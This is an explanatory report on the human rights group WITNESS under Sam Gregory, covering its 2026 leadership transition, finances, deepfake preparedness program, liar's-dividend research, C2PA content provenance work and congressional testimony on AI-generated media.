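# WITNESS under Sam Gregory and its work on deepfakes

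## WITNESS and the people who have led it, 1992 to 2026

WITNESS is an international human rights organization, based in Brooklyn, New York, that helps people use video to document abuses and get that documentation believed. The musician Peter Gabriel co-founded it in 1992. Since 2018 it has also run a program on deepfakes, realistic AI-made footage of things that never happened. Sam Gregory started that program and later became executive director, a post he left on 28 August 2026. Polly Fields, a former co-chair of the board, is now the interim executive director. WITNESS announced her appointment in its *News and Events* on 22 October 2026. The board is looking for a permanent director and had not named one by 5 December.

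### From camcorders to AI

In 1988 Gabriel travelled with Amnesty International's Human Rights Now! concert tour and took a personal video camera, then a novelty. According to WITNESS's *Our Story*, he came away convinced that accounts of abuse were being lost because nobody recorded them. On 3 March 1991, a Los Angeles plumber named George Holliday filmed police officers beating Rodney King from his balcony, and hundreds of millions of people saw the clip on the news. The following year Gabriel, the Reebok Foundation and the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights (now Human Rights First) set up WITNESS, on the premise that ordinary people with cameras could deliberately record abuses like the one Holliday had filmed by chance. Gabriel called this "Little brother turning the cameras back on big brother", according to the designer Harry Pearce's recollection on the page *WITNESS* on Gabriel's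 website.

Cameras alone achieved little, and WITNESS soon added training and advice on how to use the footage, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Calling the World as Witness* recounts. Belic's *Can I Get a Witness* describes how WITNESS worked in the early 2000s. Staff travelled to a partner group with cameras and editing equipment, trained people for up to ten days and left the equipment behind. They also worked out with the group who should see the film. Gillian Caldwell, the director at the time, told Belic that showing a video directly to decision-makers worked best. WITNESS then had 11 staff and more than 150 partner organizations in 50 countries.

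Phones ended the shortage of cameras. *Cameras Everywhere*, a report WITNESS published almost twenty years after its founding, observed that the organization's original dream was coming true without it. Activists now had cameras but lacked safety and credibility. With the Guardian Project, a group that develops privacy software, WITNESS made ObscuraCam, an app that blurs faces, and ProofMode, an app that attaches data about where and when someone shot a clip so that newsrooms and courts can trust it. WITNESS also lobbied Google for a blurring tool on YouTube and expanded its training to cover livestreaming, encryption and archiving.

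ObscuraCam removes identifying information from a video, while ProofMode adds it. An activist may need both at once, and WITNESS was dealing with that conflict before generative AI made it much more acute. WITNESS's *About Us* now lists emerging technologies, especially AI, as one of three priorities, alongside the defense of land and climate and justice in cases of conflict and state violence.

### Fakes and false claims of fakery

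*Synthetic media* means images, audio or video that AI has wholly or partly generated or altered. Most of it is harmless, such as a film dubbed with AI voices. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that realistically shows a person or event saying or doing something that did not happen.

*Content provenance* is a record, attached or linked to a file, of where the file came from and how it changed. A *watermark* is a signal inside the content itself that software can read to identify the source. In a November 2026 post, WITNESS loosely described provenance as a form of watermark, but the difference matters in practice because a screenshot loses an attached record and may preserve a signal in the pixels. An *AI detection tool* is software that uses neither and instead estimates from a file's contents whether AI made or altered it, so it can mistake a fake for a genuine recording or the reverse.

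The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. If Holliday's tape surfaced today, someone could circulate a deepfake in which King attacks the officers, or the officers' defenders could say that AI made the tape. Saying so would require no money or technical skill, and it would work as long as the public knew that convincing fakes exist.

An organization built on video evidence has to defend genuine footage as well as catch fakes. Exposing a deepfake protects the people it would have deceived, but it doesn't help a woman when the police dismiss her genuine recording of a killing. She has to show that AI did not make it, perhaps from a compressed copy on a cheap phone, and perhaps without revealing who she is. WITNESS's own work also carries a risk, because loud warnings that nobody can trust their eyes any more help people with something to deny.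 When Fields joined the board in 2019, WITNESS was already writing that synthetic media and misinformation were creating "a culture of disbelief". It made the same point in November 2026 when it launched Reality Check, a joint initiative on AI and documentary film.

### Caldwell, Thijm and Gregory

Caldwell had used undercover cameras to investigate Russian traffickers of women before WITNESS recruited her as executive director in 1998, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Police Violence, Video, and Truth Telling at WITNESS*. Yvette Alberdingk Thijm, an attorney with a background in media and technology, succeeded her in 2008, a year after the first iPhone was released. She led WITNESS for 15 years.

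Gregory had arrived in 2000, under Caldwell. He graduated from Oxford and the Harvard Kennedy School and later completed a doctorate at the University of Westminster, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sam Gregory*. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Witness Inc* list him as program director from the year ending June 2015 through the year ending June 2022. He began the deepfake program, "Prepare, Don't Panic", in that job in 2018. Tech Policy Press' *Sam Gregory* describes it as the first global civil society initiative on deepfakes, though this is a contributor's biography, which people usually supply themselves.

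WITNESS announced Sam Gregory's promotion to executive director on 4 April 2023, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Archive for the 'Witness' Category*. In *Introducing Sam Gregory, our new Executive Director*, board co-chairs Monica Aleman and Polly Fields wrote that the board had chosen Gregory, who already directed WITNESS's programs and strategy, after an extensive global search with a recruitment firm and input from staff. Tax filings list Thijm as a director through June 2023, so the handover seems to have taken a few months.

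The strategy most closely tied to Gregory's name is "Fortify the Truth". In his staff biography, WITNESS credited him with spearheading it. The strategy predates his time as director, however. Thijm was already calling "Fortifying the Truth" the new strategic vision when WITNESS welcomed three board members who first appear in the filing for the year to June 2022. Gregory was a senior figure then and may well have shaped it. WITNESS now describes the aim as ensuring that "real evidence of human rights violations can't be ignored, discredited, or faked". Gabriel saw in 1988 that such evidence was being ignored. AI has since made the problems of discredited and faked evidence much worse.

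In 2024 WITNESS won the first Peabody Award for Global Impact. The Peabodys are long-established American awards for broadcasting and digital media. The judges praised WITNESS for "tirelessly championing the power of emergent media technologies" in defense of human rights. The award recognized three decades of work with video, so it isn't strong evidence that the deepfake program in particular succeeded.

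### The change of director in 2026

In July 2026 WITNESS announced that Gregory would step down on 28 August, after 25 years with the organization and three and a half as executive director. The board co-chairs, Adelin Cai and Leonardo Custódio, thanked him warmly. Gregory said he would keep championing the organization "from a different vantage point". Neither he nor the board gave a reason, named his next job or said who would be in charge between his last day and the arrival of an interim director. In its October post about Fields, WITNESS described the departure as "Sam Gregory's decision to step down", and no public source explains it further.

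The board's Transition Committee had promised an external search for the interim post. Nearly eight weeks after Gregory left, WITNESS announced the appointment of Fields, the board's secretary, who gave up her seat to take the job. She was new to the staff but had joined the board in June 2019 and co-chaired it from 2021 to 2024, so she had helped to appoint Gregory.

Her career before that was mostly in philanthropy and global health. She was the first chief of staff of President Clinton's HIV/AIDS Initiative. She was also head of social impact at the software company Dropbox, and launched the Dropbox Foundation before the company went public in 2018, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Polly Fields*. The foundation began funding WITNESS before she joined the board, and WITNESS announced it as the latest partner to invest in its growth plan. She therefore knows WITNESS as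 both a funder and a board member, which may prove useful given the state of its accounts. Nothing in her published record suggests that she specializes in AI.

Gregory sits on the board of the Scott Trust, which owns *The Guardian*, and is a visiting scholar at American University. He joined the board while still at WITNESS, so notices from that time, such as InPublishing's *Sam Gregory joins the Scott Trust board*, list a title he no longer holds.

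### Money and staff

WITNESS spent between $3.4 million and $4.1 million a year from 2012 to 2021, according to tax filings that ProPublica collects. Its spending then rose to $6.4 million in the year to June 2023 and $7.5 million in the year after. Income exceeded spending in each of the seven years to June 2024, and net assets rose from $2.3 million to $14.5 million over that time.

WITNESS's *Financial Statements* (2025), its latest audited accounts, show that income fell from $8.3 million to $4.9 million in the year to 30 June 2025. Spending held at $7.7 million, and net assets dropped to $11.5 million. WITNESS restructured, mainly by cutting jobs, at a cost of $320,026.

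WITNESS's income fell less sharply than its accounts suggest. Under the accounting rules, it records an unconditional grant when the donor promises it, even if the money arrives over several years, so a year with many new pledges makes the next one look poor. After adjustment for the change in unpaid pledges, the grant money received fell from roughly $6.2 million to $5.5 million, or by about an eighth, while reported contributions fell by nearly half. This still left a gap, and day-to-day operations used up $1.9 million in cash. The board has set aside an operating reserve of $4.1 million, a little more than six months' spending.

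Dependence on a few donors is probably the larger worry. Two donors supplied about 53% of contributions in the year to June 2025. Denmark's foreign ministry had paid about $1.9 million by then toward work on digital democracy, under a grant that ends on 31 December 2026. Grantable's *Witness Inc*, a compilation from tax filings, lists the Skoll Fund ($600,000), the Ford Foundation ($333,333) and the MacArthur Foundation ($250,000) among the funders for 2024.

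WITNESS spends most of its money on staff, so a shortfall soon affects staffing. An older job notice, WITNESS's *Global People Specialist*, mentions a 50-person team. By June 2026, WITNESS's *Our Team* put the number at about 30, on five continents. The two figures may count staff slightly differently, but given the restructuring between them, it is fairly clear that the team shrank.

### Who decides what

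The board appoints the executive director and controls the reserve. Gabriel chaired it until June 2021, when Aleman and Fields replaced him and the board's president, Regan Ralph. WITNESS said at the time that Gabriel would remain a member. More recent members include Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla; Irene Mwendwa, a technology-policy lawyer; and Suzanne Stoller, a former Google adviser.

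The executive director sets the direction of the programs. According to the job description in WITNESS's *Deputy Executive Director*, a deputy advises on that direction, turns it into a budgeted three-to-five-year plan, and manages the senior leadership team day to day. WITNESS hired Shantha Rau Barriga from Human Rights Watch as its first deputy executive director and Leandro Ramos from Greenpeace Brasil as global programs director. The June 2026 team page included Ramos but not Barriga, so the division of duties in the job description may no longer apply. Fields's job is to carry out the existing strategy with the senior leadership team and prepare for a permanent director. Any major change in strategy, including on AI, will presumably wait for that person.

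A small team called Technology Threats and Opportunities does WITNESS's AI work. Its associate director is Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher on digital repression who came from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Jacobo Castellanos coordinates the team and represents WITNESS as co-chair of a task force on threats and harms at the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a technical standard for provenance. Gregory used to co-chair the same task force. Bruna Martins dos Santos handles policy and advocacy from Berlin. The technologist shirin anlen, who writes her name in lower case, and Zuzanna Wojciak, who has a background in human rights law, wrote TRIED, the team's 2025 checklist for judging whether AI detection tools work in practice. Raquel Vazquez Llorente was the team's head of law and policy in December 2023. That month, as *Posts Tagged ‘Witness (human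 rights group)’* on humanrightsdefenders.blog notes, she argued in a post for the Council on Foreign Relations that AI policy has to incorporate fundamental human rights. At the end of November 2026, three months after Gregory left, WITNESS still listed Wojciak and Martins dos Santos on the team.

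## "Prepare, Don't Panic": the deepfake program from 2018

Gregory's program began with a one-day meeting on 11 June 2018, a few months after deepfakes first appeared online. WITNESS and First Draft, a Harvard-based project on misinformation, invited 30 technologists, machine learning specialists, academics, human rights researchers and journalists. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without identifying who said it. WITNESS's summary of the meeting, *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), therefore names no speakers.

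Most deepfakes then came from generative adversarial networks. One neural network produces images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and the competition improves both. Some researchers at the meeting found this reassuring because the same method can train detectors. They argued that detection should keep up, perhaps with a delay, as long as someone collected examples of each new kind of fake. Participants who worked at platforms or with vulnerable communities were more worried. Faked content was already setting off communal riots, and a single convincing fake of a politician could do far more harm.

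Even an accurate detector would cause trouble on a large platform. WITNESS gave the example of a false positive rate of 0.001, which means one genuine video in a thousand is wrongly flagged. If users uploaded a million genuine videos a day, the detector would wrongly flag a thousand of them, including some footage of real abuses. WITNESS set one observation in its own box, "We should be more worried about the inability to show anything is real," and much of what the program argued later follows from it.

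The meeting produced eight recommendations. WITNESS took on research into tracking a file's origin and edits, which led to its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. Participants also wanted platforms to coordinate their policies and to build a reverse video search, which would let a fact-checker find earlier copies of a clip. They asked for threat models tailored to groups such as journalists, joint training for forensic scientists and open-source investigators, playbooks for likely crises, and further research. Finally, they recommended bringing in people from the Global South and from marginalized communities in the US and Europe, along with lawyers, policymakers and artists, few of whom had attended the meeting.

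### Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia

WITNESS held its first national meeting on deepfakes in São Paulo on 25 July 2019, after an earlier session with grassroots activists. The participants included journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and activists from the favelas, Brazil's poor urban settlements. WITNESS's report *Deepfakes: Prepare Now (Perspectives from Brazil)* lists their priorities, starting with attacks on the reputations of journalists and activists, followed by sexual images of public figures and attacks on social movements. Participants also feared that courts and newsrooms would stop trusting video. Fact-checkers had no easy way to trace an old clip that someone had renamed and reposted on WhatsApp, so they considered deepfake detection a luxury.

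Thirty people from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda, Zimbabwe, Britain and Italy met at the University of Pretoria on 26 November 2019. As Johnson (2020) recounts in *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes*, they used colored dots to sort a board of threats. They identified three threats as priorities that needed the most cooperation: attacks on the credibility of public figures, activists and journalists; gender-based attacks on activists and journalists; and "poisoning the well", which means slipping a few convincing fakes into a leak of genuine material.

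On 3 March 2020, WITNESS held a workshop in Kuala Lumpur for South and Southeast Asia. The 35 participants came from Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Taiwan and Thailand, according to WITNESS's *Workshop report from 1st regional meeting* (2020). They ranked a "zero trust" world as the greatest threat, especially because of the danger to elections and journalism. Among more specific threats, they worried most about gender-based attacks on activists and journalists. Some participants spoke of a "truthpocalypse", though WITNESS itself disliked apocalyptic language.

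WITNESS later remarked on how consistent the answers were across these meetings. That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the threats on the Pretoria board came from earlier workshops and participants sorted them after a morning of briefings. WITNESS had also chosen many of its guests because they had already dealt with similar harms.

American debate at the time centered on foreign powers making a deepfake of a senior official. In Pretoria, grassroots groups were more afraid that their own governments might use a doctored video to justify a police operation or frame an activist. Participants in Kuala Lumpur had similar fears about Myanmar, West Papua, Sri Lanka and southern Thailand. In December 2019, WITNESS concluded that people's fears depended heavily on how much they trusted their government and how much dissent it tolerated.

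The Pretoria group also commented on Twitter's draft policy on synthetic media. Most wanted labels on misleading posts, with removal only in the worst cases, because fact-checkers can't easily debunk a post that has been removed. Twitter's final policy provided for labels and covered crude edits as well as deepfakes, while Facebook's special rule covered only AI-made fakes. Twitter's policy was close to what the participants wanted, but that doesn't show that they influenced it.

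### The argument against panic

Gregory explained his reasoning in December 2019 in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*. He worried about talk of deepfakes as much as deepfakes themselves, because headlines about the "end of truth" help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine clip. Favela groups had told WITNESS that officials could challenge any footage of police or military violence by claiming that deepfakes were common. Gregory expected false claims that footage was fake to cause as much trouble as actual fakes.

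Gregory had a point about the headlines. In *Conjecturing fearful futures*, Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021) analyzed English-language news stories from January 2018 to July 2019 and found that journalists were imagining worst cases that had not happened. In July 2021, on WITNESS's *media forensics* blog page, Gregory described a deepfake panic in Myanmar over a video that probably wasn't a deepfake.

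Actual deepfakes mostly hurt women. Johnson cites a finding that 96% of deepfakes online targeted women, usually with sexual content made without their consent. Someone also put the face of a prominent Indian journalist into a fake sex video, which went viral. The percentage counts deepfakes rather than damage, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even when everyone watching knows it is fake. The program put much of its effort into detection tools and provenance records, which do little for her.

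Most deceptive video in 2019 involved no AI. People reposted old clips with false captions, cut them or slowed them down, and WITNESS called the results "shallowfakes". At the Pretoria workshop, a speaker from Media Monitoring Africa, a South African watchdog, described footage of a burning building in India that people had passed off as South African. Clips like that had helped set off xenophobic attacks. In India, someone cut the educational message from the end of a staged child-abduction video, and the rumors that followed led to lynchings.

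Because deepfakes were still rare, Gregory thought there was time to prepare, provided that the people most exposed took part. Otherwise, officials in Washington and Brussels and companies in Silicon Valley would set the rules for everyone. As a precedent, he cited platforms' attempts to remove graphic and terrorist content, which had also taken down hundreds of thousands of videos documenting war crimes in Syria. He also worried that governments would copy laws against "deceptive" media and use them against legitimate political speech.

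In 2021 Gregory published an article in the academic journal *Journalism* on how deepfakes, and technology for proving authenticity, affect people who film abuses, activists who take part from a distance, and civic journalists. In his doctoral thesis, *From Social Media to Deepfakes* (2024), he acknowledged that he did his research from a position of "privileged proximity and access" as a WITNESS employee. Workshops and projects like his are a good way to learn what activists fear, but they can't measure how often those fears come true.

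### The TED talk and the burden on viewers

In November 2023, Gregory gave a TED Democracy talk called "When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?" According to WITNESS's *Sam Gregory on AI and Trust at TED Democracy*, he argued that the burden of spotting synthetic media should shift from ordinary viewers to institutions and technology companies.

WITNESS had held much of this view for years. Its briefing paper *Deepfakes* (April 2020) advised against teaching people that they should be able to spot deepfakes, because visible glitches would disappear as the technology improved. Participants at Pretoria had heard that soon after researchers published the tip that deepfakes don't blink, developers added more blinking. Experiments support the advice. The literature review *Can deepfakes manipulate us* cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real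 videos and overrated their own ability.

Gregory had changed his mind about the urgency of the problem and about elections. In an early 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, he recalled telling people in 2018, 2020 and even 2022 to stop hyping the danger to elections. "Prepare" had once meant anticipating a threat two or three years away, but by the time of the interview, anyone could clone a voice with a minute of audio and a cheap or free tool, and fake recordings of politicians had circulated in Slovakia, Britain and Bangladesh.

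Two of the three steps Gregory described in his TED talk were access to detection and better provenance. He wanted to equip journalists, human rights defenders, election officials and civil society leaders with detectors, but not everyone, because people quickly learn to defeat tools that are open to all. WITNESS uses the term "detection equity gap" for the difference between what detection tools can do in tests and what they currently do for the people who most need them. Fact-checkers from across Asia told Gregory in December 2023 that they lacked the tools, skills and money. The Kuala Lumpur participants had asked for access to detection almost four years earlier.

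### Do false claims of fakery work?

Three political scientists tested the liar's dividend directly in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno 2024, *The Liar's Dividend*). Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The experiments used four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, none of whom was still in office or running for it.

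In two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch the remarks on video or read a transcript. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement dismissing the story as fake. In one version of the statement, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. Finally, participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

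Against text, both false statements raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by the standards of the field. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of readers opposed a politician who gave no response, compared with 32–34% after a claim of fakery. In a separate text-only experiment, claiming misinformation also worked better than apologizing. However, fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

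Video was much harder to deny. The appeal to uncertainty failed in both experiments. The appeal to supporters failed in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfake technology fell from 22% to 8%. That fits Gregory's view that greater awareness makes denial easier, but Schiff and colleagues could not rule out other explanations. The second experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been high, and drew its participants from a different survey platform.

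These results count against the strongest fears about the liar's dividend. They also give little support to the idea that false cries of "fake" destroy trust more broadly, since trust in the media generally did not fall. But the experiments ended in 2022, before convincing AI video was easy to make, and they tested Americans' opinions of politicians. If a woman films a killing by police, an editor may hold her footage back or a court may demand proof, even if most viewers believe her. A denial can take up her time and require expert help even when it doesn't persuade the public.

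WITNESS sees such cases through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which it started in March 2023 to pass suspected fakes from journalists and rights groups to forensic experts. Gregory told the Carnegie Council that perhaps most of the cases involved people using the fear of AI to dismiss real footage. The cases can't be used to estimate how common this tactic is, because people send the service only material that is already in dispute.

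### Deepfakes in elections

By the end of 2024, after a year of major elections, many commentators had concluded that AI had not swung them. There were good reasons to expect this. Schiff and colleagues explain in their review of earlier research that fake news makes up a small part of what most people see, and that its audience may be mostly committed partisans. Some studies also question whether a deepfake persuades people any better than a false story in text. Gregory himself had noted that politicians can lie without AI.

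WITNESS replied in June 2025 with *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, in which shirin anlen argued that the verdict on elections missed the point. Journalists and human rights defenders still faced suspected fakes that their tools could not confirm or rule out, particularly among the Global Majority, WITNESS's term for the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and their descendants. In one case from Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own promises as a deepfake, although he had made them in front of several cameras and a large crowd.

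This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks deepfakes did no harm because they didn't swing an election. It isn't evidence that deepfakes changed any result in 2024, and anlen did not say they had. Her five cases show that detection tools fail in important situations, but WITNESS selected the cases, so they can't show how often the tools fail. She also wrote of "the collapse of public trust in any shared reality", which is close to the rhetoric Gregory had warned against in 2019.

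### How the early forecasts turned out

The 2018 warning that people would struggle to prove footage was real has held up well. Politicians and officials dismiss real footage as deepfakes, and experts have to spend time checking genuine recordings. The larger prediction that nobody would believe anything has much less support, and the experiments on video are evidence against it.

Those who were optimistic about detection in 2018 were mostly wrong about how it would work in practice. Some participants hoped that within five years platforms would have robust systems for finding deepfakes and the public would know what questions to ask. In early 2024 Gregory said the world was not particularly well prepared. Detectors had improved, but a tool that works on clean files in the lab may fail on compressed audio in Khmer.

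Gregory's caution about video soon became outdated. In early 2024 he correctly told the Carnegie Council that nobody could yet generate a realistic video from a sentence of text, though he added that progress was fast. By June 2025, anlen was describing a large amount of synthetic footage from the conflict between Israel and Iran, much of it made with little effort to look real.

Participants in 2018 also asked when deepfakes would become as common as crude fakes. Crude fakes still circulate. During the 2025 Los Angeles protests over immigration raids, AI-made videos of National Guard deployments spread alongside old clips that chatbots had captioned incorrectly.

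## Content provenance, Congress and regulation, 2019 to 2026

Content provenance could show when and where someone shot an old clip that now circulates with a false caption. The leading technical standard comes from C2PA, whose members include Microsoft, Adobe, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the BBC, and the signed records that follow it are called Content Credentials. WITNESS wants such records to help people who film abuses, but it has warned since 2019 that they could expose those people or discredit anyone who doesn't have them.

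### One photograph, from camera to platform

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a police line at a protest with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera writes a few details into the file, such as the time, the camera model and the fact that a sensor captured the image. It may add the location if the photographer allows it.

The camera also computes a hash of the image. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Because the record contains the hash, nobody can simply move the record to another picture.

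Someone could still write a false record with a correct hash, so the camera signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to the signer, usually a company or a device. If a forger changes the recorded time, the signature check fails.

Next, the photographer crops the picture and brightens it. The pixels have changed, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard writes and signs a second record, which lists the edits, links to the camera's record and contains a hash of the new version. WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, a set of slides, depicts provenance as a chain in which each person who handles the file adds a signed entry. A viewer with the right software can check the signatures, read the list of edits and confirm that the picture has not changed since the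 last entry.

The chain often breaks when the photographer posts the picture. Platforms usually compress images, which changes the hash, and many strip out attached data. A platform could write and sign a new entry for the compression. If it strips the record instead, viewers can't tell that the picture ever had one. An invisible watermark can help software that looks for it find a stored copy of the record.

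In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where many viewers would miss it. The test was small, but it covered many of the places where people are likely to see deepfakes.

Even an intact record shows only that a particular device or program signed a particular account of the file. The scene could still be staged, and the caption could name the wrong city. Gregory's written testimony to the House of Representatives, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), gives the example of a state-sponsored television channel that documents its footage perfectly but reports unreliably. A citizen journalist may be telling the truth without having any credentials.

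### "Ticks or It Didn't Happen"

Gabriela Ivens and Gregory worked through these problems before C2PA existed, in WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019). They conducted 21 interviews and reviewed seven tools that attach verification data at the moment of capture. WITNESS had helped to build one of the tools, ProofMode, so the report was partly a criticism of its own approach. It sets out 14 dilemmas, on subjects including courts, newsrooms, data storage and blockchains. Its main concerns are exposure, exclusion and disbelief.

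Exposure is most dangerous for people who film abuses. All the tools collected location and network signals. Ivens and Gregory compared this data to the tiny yellow dots that color printers add to every page. Those dots helped investigators identify Reality Winner, who leaked an American intelligence report in 2017. A signature on a secret video of a politician taking a bribe might help convict the politician, or it might lead a corrupt police officer to whoever filmed it. Yemeni human rights advocates who used an app called Tella were so afraid of the extra data that they turned it off.

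Better design reduces the danger. Truepic, a commercial tool, let users share their exact location, only the city or nothing at all. It also advised users at risk not to photograph the inside of their homes. But people make mistakes under stress, and others in the picture may not have agreed to have their exact location recorded. Platforms also strip most metadata from the public copy, so viewers can't use it to check the picture. They keep that metadata themselves, and courts have asked for it, so the person who posted the picture can still be traced.

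People are excluded when their phones can't produce the record. In 2019 most of the tools worked only in English. Old phones and weak GPS signals caused trouble, as did phones whose owners had removed the manufacturer's restrictions, because the tools could not verify the location those phones reported. Amber Authenticate worked mainly with American law enforcement to authenticate body-camera footage, so at a violent protest only the officer's video would come with technical proof.

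The toolmakers told WITNESS that they did not want people to distrust unmarked footage. Ivens and Gregory doubted that the makers' intentions would matter much once regulators or the public expected a verification tick. They called this a "ratchet effect", in which each new means of proof raises the standard for people who can't afford it or use it safely. They wanted verification to be optional, and one signal of trust among several.

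The interviews show that these risks are plausible, but they don't measure how viewers respond when a mark is missing. Few people see Content Credentials now, so a missing one probably does little harm, but the danger would grow if the system succeeded. It's also hard to keep a record optional in practice. A freelancer who is legally free to leave out her location still has little choice if every newsroom requires it.

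### WITNESS inside C2PA

WITNESS joined C2PA when the coalition formed in 2021. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, explain that joining early let WITNESS influence both the standard and the rules for writing it. WITNESS helped draft C2PA's Guiding Principles, under which, as WITNESS (2021) reported, specifications "MUST be reviewed with a critical eye toward potential abuse and misuse". In later technical arguments, WITNESS could appeal to a commitment that Adobe or Microsoft had already accepted.

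WITNESS also pressed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which Gregory co-chaired. The group looks for security weaknesses in the standard and ways people could misuse it. WITNESS led the work on misuse. C2PA says its method was adapted from Microsoft's framework for modelling harms and the human rights assessments of BSR, a consultancy. The assessment current in 2025 lists 38 potential harms, from denial of important services to physical injury, and steps to reduce each one. WITNESS held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok to inform the assessment.

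The standard reflects several of WITNESS's requests. Creators need not disclose their identity, people can redact some sensitive data, and products should let creators opt in. WITNESS can't claim sole credit, since it acknowledged in 2021 that other members had pushed for similar protections.

These protections depend on the companies that build the products. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that a product could override some of the standard's privacy guidance. It also describes a disagreement among C2PA's users, some of whom want creators' identities always attached to their work to protect their rights. That requirement could endanger a photographer in hiding.

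WITNESS largely shares this criticism. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory conceded that companies may ignore C2PA's non-binding guidance, or point to it as proof that they have dealt with human rights. They also thought it was too early to tell whether the harm assessment would prevail against commercial pressure. After C2PA decided to certify products, WITNESS asked for an independent body that would examine products that comply technically but cause harm, and could recommend that they lose their certificates. In June 2025 this was still a concept.

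In 2026 WITNESS returned to the subject in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which describes seven scenarios in which a hostile actor exploits provenance systems. WITNESS says they show how the technology could reveal identities, profile behavior and aid surveillance in some settings. Leaving a name out of the record isn't enough to protect someone's identity, because several pictures that share a device, a neighborhood and a time of day may point to one person.

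### The Senate hearing

Gregory brought the same concerns to a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection on 12 September 2023. The printed record, Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes his spoken and written testimony and his later answers to senators. He asked Congress to do five things:

- consult the communities that AI affects most before it settled on rules for watermarks, provenance and disclosure;
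- promote a standard way to disclose AI-made content, while keeping provenance optional for other media;
- prohibit provenance systems from including personal data by default;
- pass a comprehensive privacy law, with a way for people to keep their data out of AI training;
- pay for research on detection, and for tools that let consumers see provenance.

Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired the hearing, asked how a system could inform viewers without exposing creators. Gregory replied that the important question about AI-made content is "how", not "who". He said viewers need to know that AI generated a voice or replaced a background. The name of the person who typed the prompt might be useful, he said, but "it could be helpful to the wrong people".

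This rule explains why he wanted to treat AI output and camera footage differently. A company can mark everything its image generator produces without identifying any user, while a record of genuine footage concerns a real person at a real place and time. Gregory accepted that the law might require disclosure for AI content in some cases, but he wanted provenance for everything else to remain voluntary.

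Senator Amy Klobuchar, two Republicans and another Democrat had just introduced a bill against fraudulent AI content in political advertising. Klobuchar asked whether elections were at risk if voters could not tell what AI had made. Gregory said yes, and suggested election material as a good place to start with visible labels and embedded data, provided that the law protected satire. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked who should be in charge of the response to deepfakes, he praised the Federal Trade Commission's work for consumers but said he was not well placed to identify gaps in the law.

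Another witness, Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University, wanted Congress to require that every AI model that produces content label it and come with a tool that reads the label. In his written answers, Gregory said that people have a right to know when content is substantially AI-made, particularly where they would not expect it, but he advised against a blanket requirement to disclose AI in audiovisual content. His two answers are compatible if the duty to disclose depends on context, but he left Congress to decide when disclosure should be required.

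### The case against labels

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a statement for the hearing that broad disclosure rules would cover search engines, spellcheckers and voice assistants. She said people would stop reading AI notices if nearly every product carried one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also favors light regulation, opposed rigid transparency mandates. He warned that they could cause delays, expose trade secrets and invite political interference with speech, though he was mainly objecting to compulsory audits and demands that companies explain their algorithms.

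Gregory had already accepted part of Huddleston's point. He told the committee that simply disclosing the use of AI may not help much when a real video has a synthetic soundtrack, and that people can easily crop out a visible mark. He preferred a record of the "recipe", showing which parts AI made and how. Such a record is more informative than a label, but it only helps people who open it, and most viewers scrolling through a feed presumably won't.

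The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, partly agreed with WITNESS about provenance. Its analyst Hodan Omaar opposed compulsory AI notices, but she wanted the government's standards agency to support provenance and cited C2PA approvingly. Rob Strayer, who represented technology companies at the hearing, also endorsed an open provenance standard. But Omaar described metadata that could include the author, date and location, which WITNESS wanted systems to leave out unless the creator chose to add them.

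### The House testimony and the arrival of AI video

On 8 November 2023 Gregory submitted testimony to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology. He wrote that people could already clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, create an image from a sentence and make a fake nude from an ordinary photograph. But a convincing video of a complex scene remained "out of the reach of most people" without money, skill and computing power.

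Gregory expected that description to become outdated, saying that the tools would only get better. In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which turns a written prompt into realistic video with matching sound. The host of *Straight to Video*, a podcast episode with Gregory about Sora 2, said that WITNESS seemed to have been preparing the world for such a moment.

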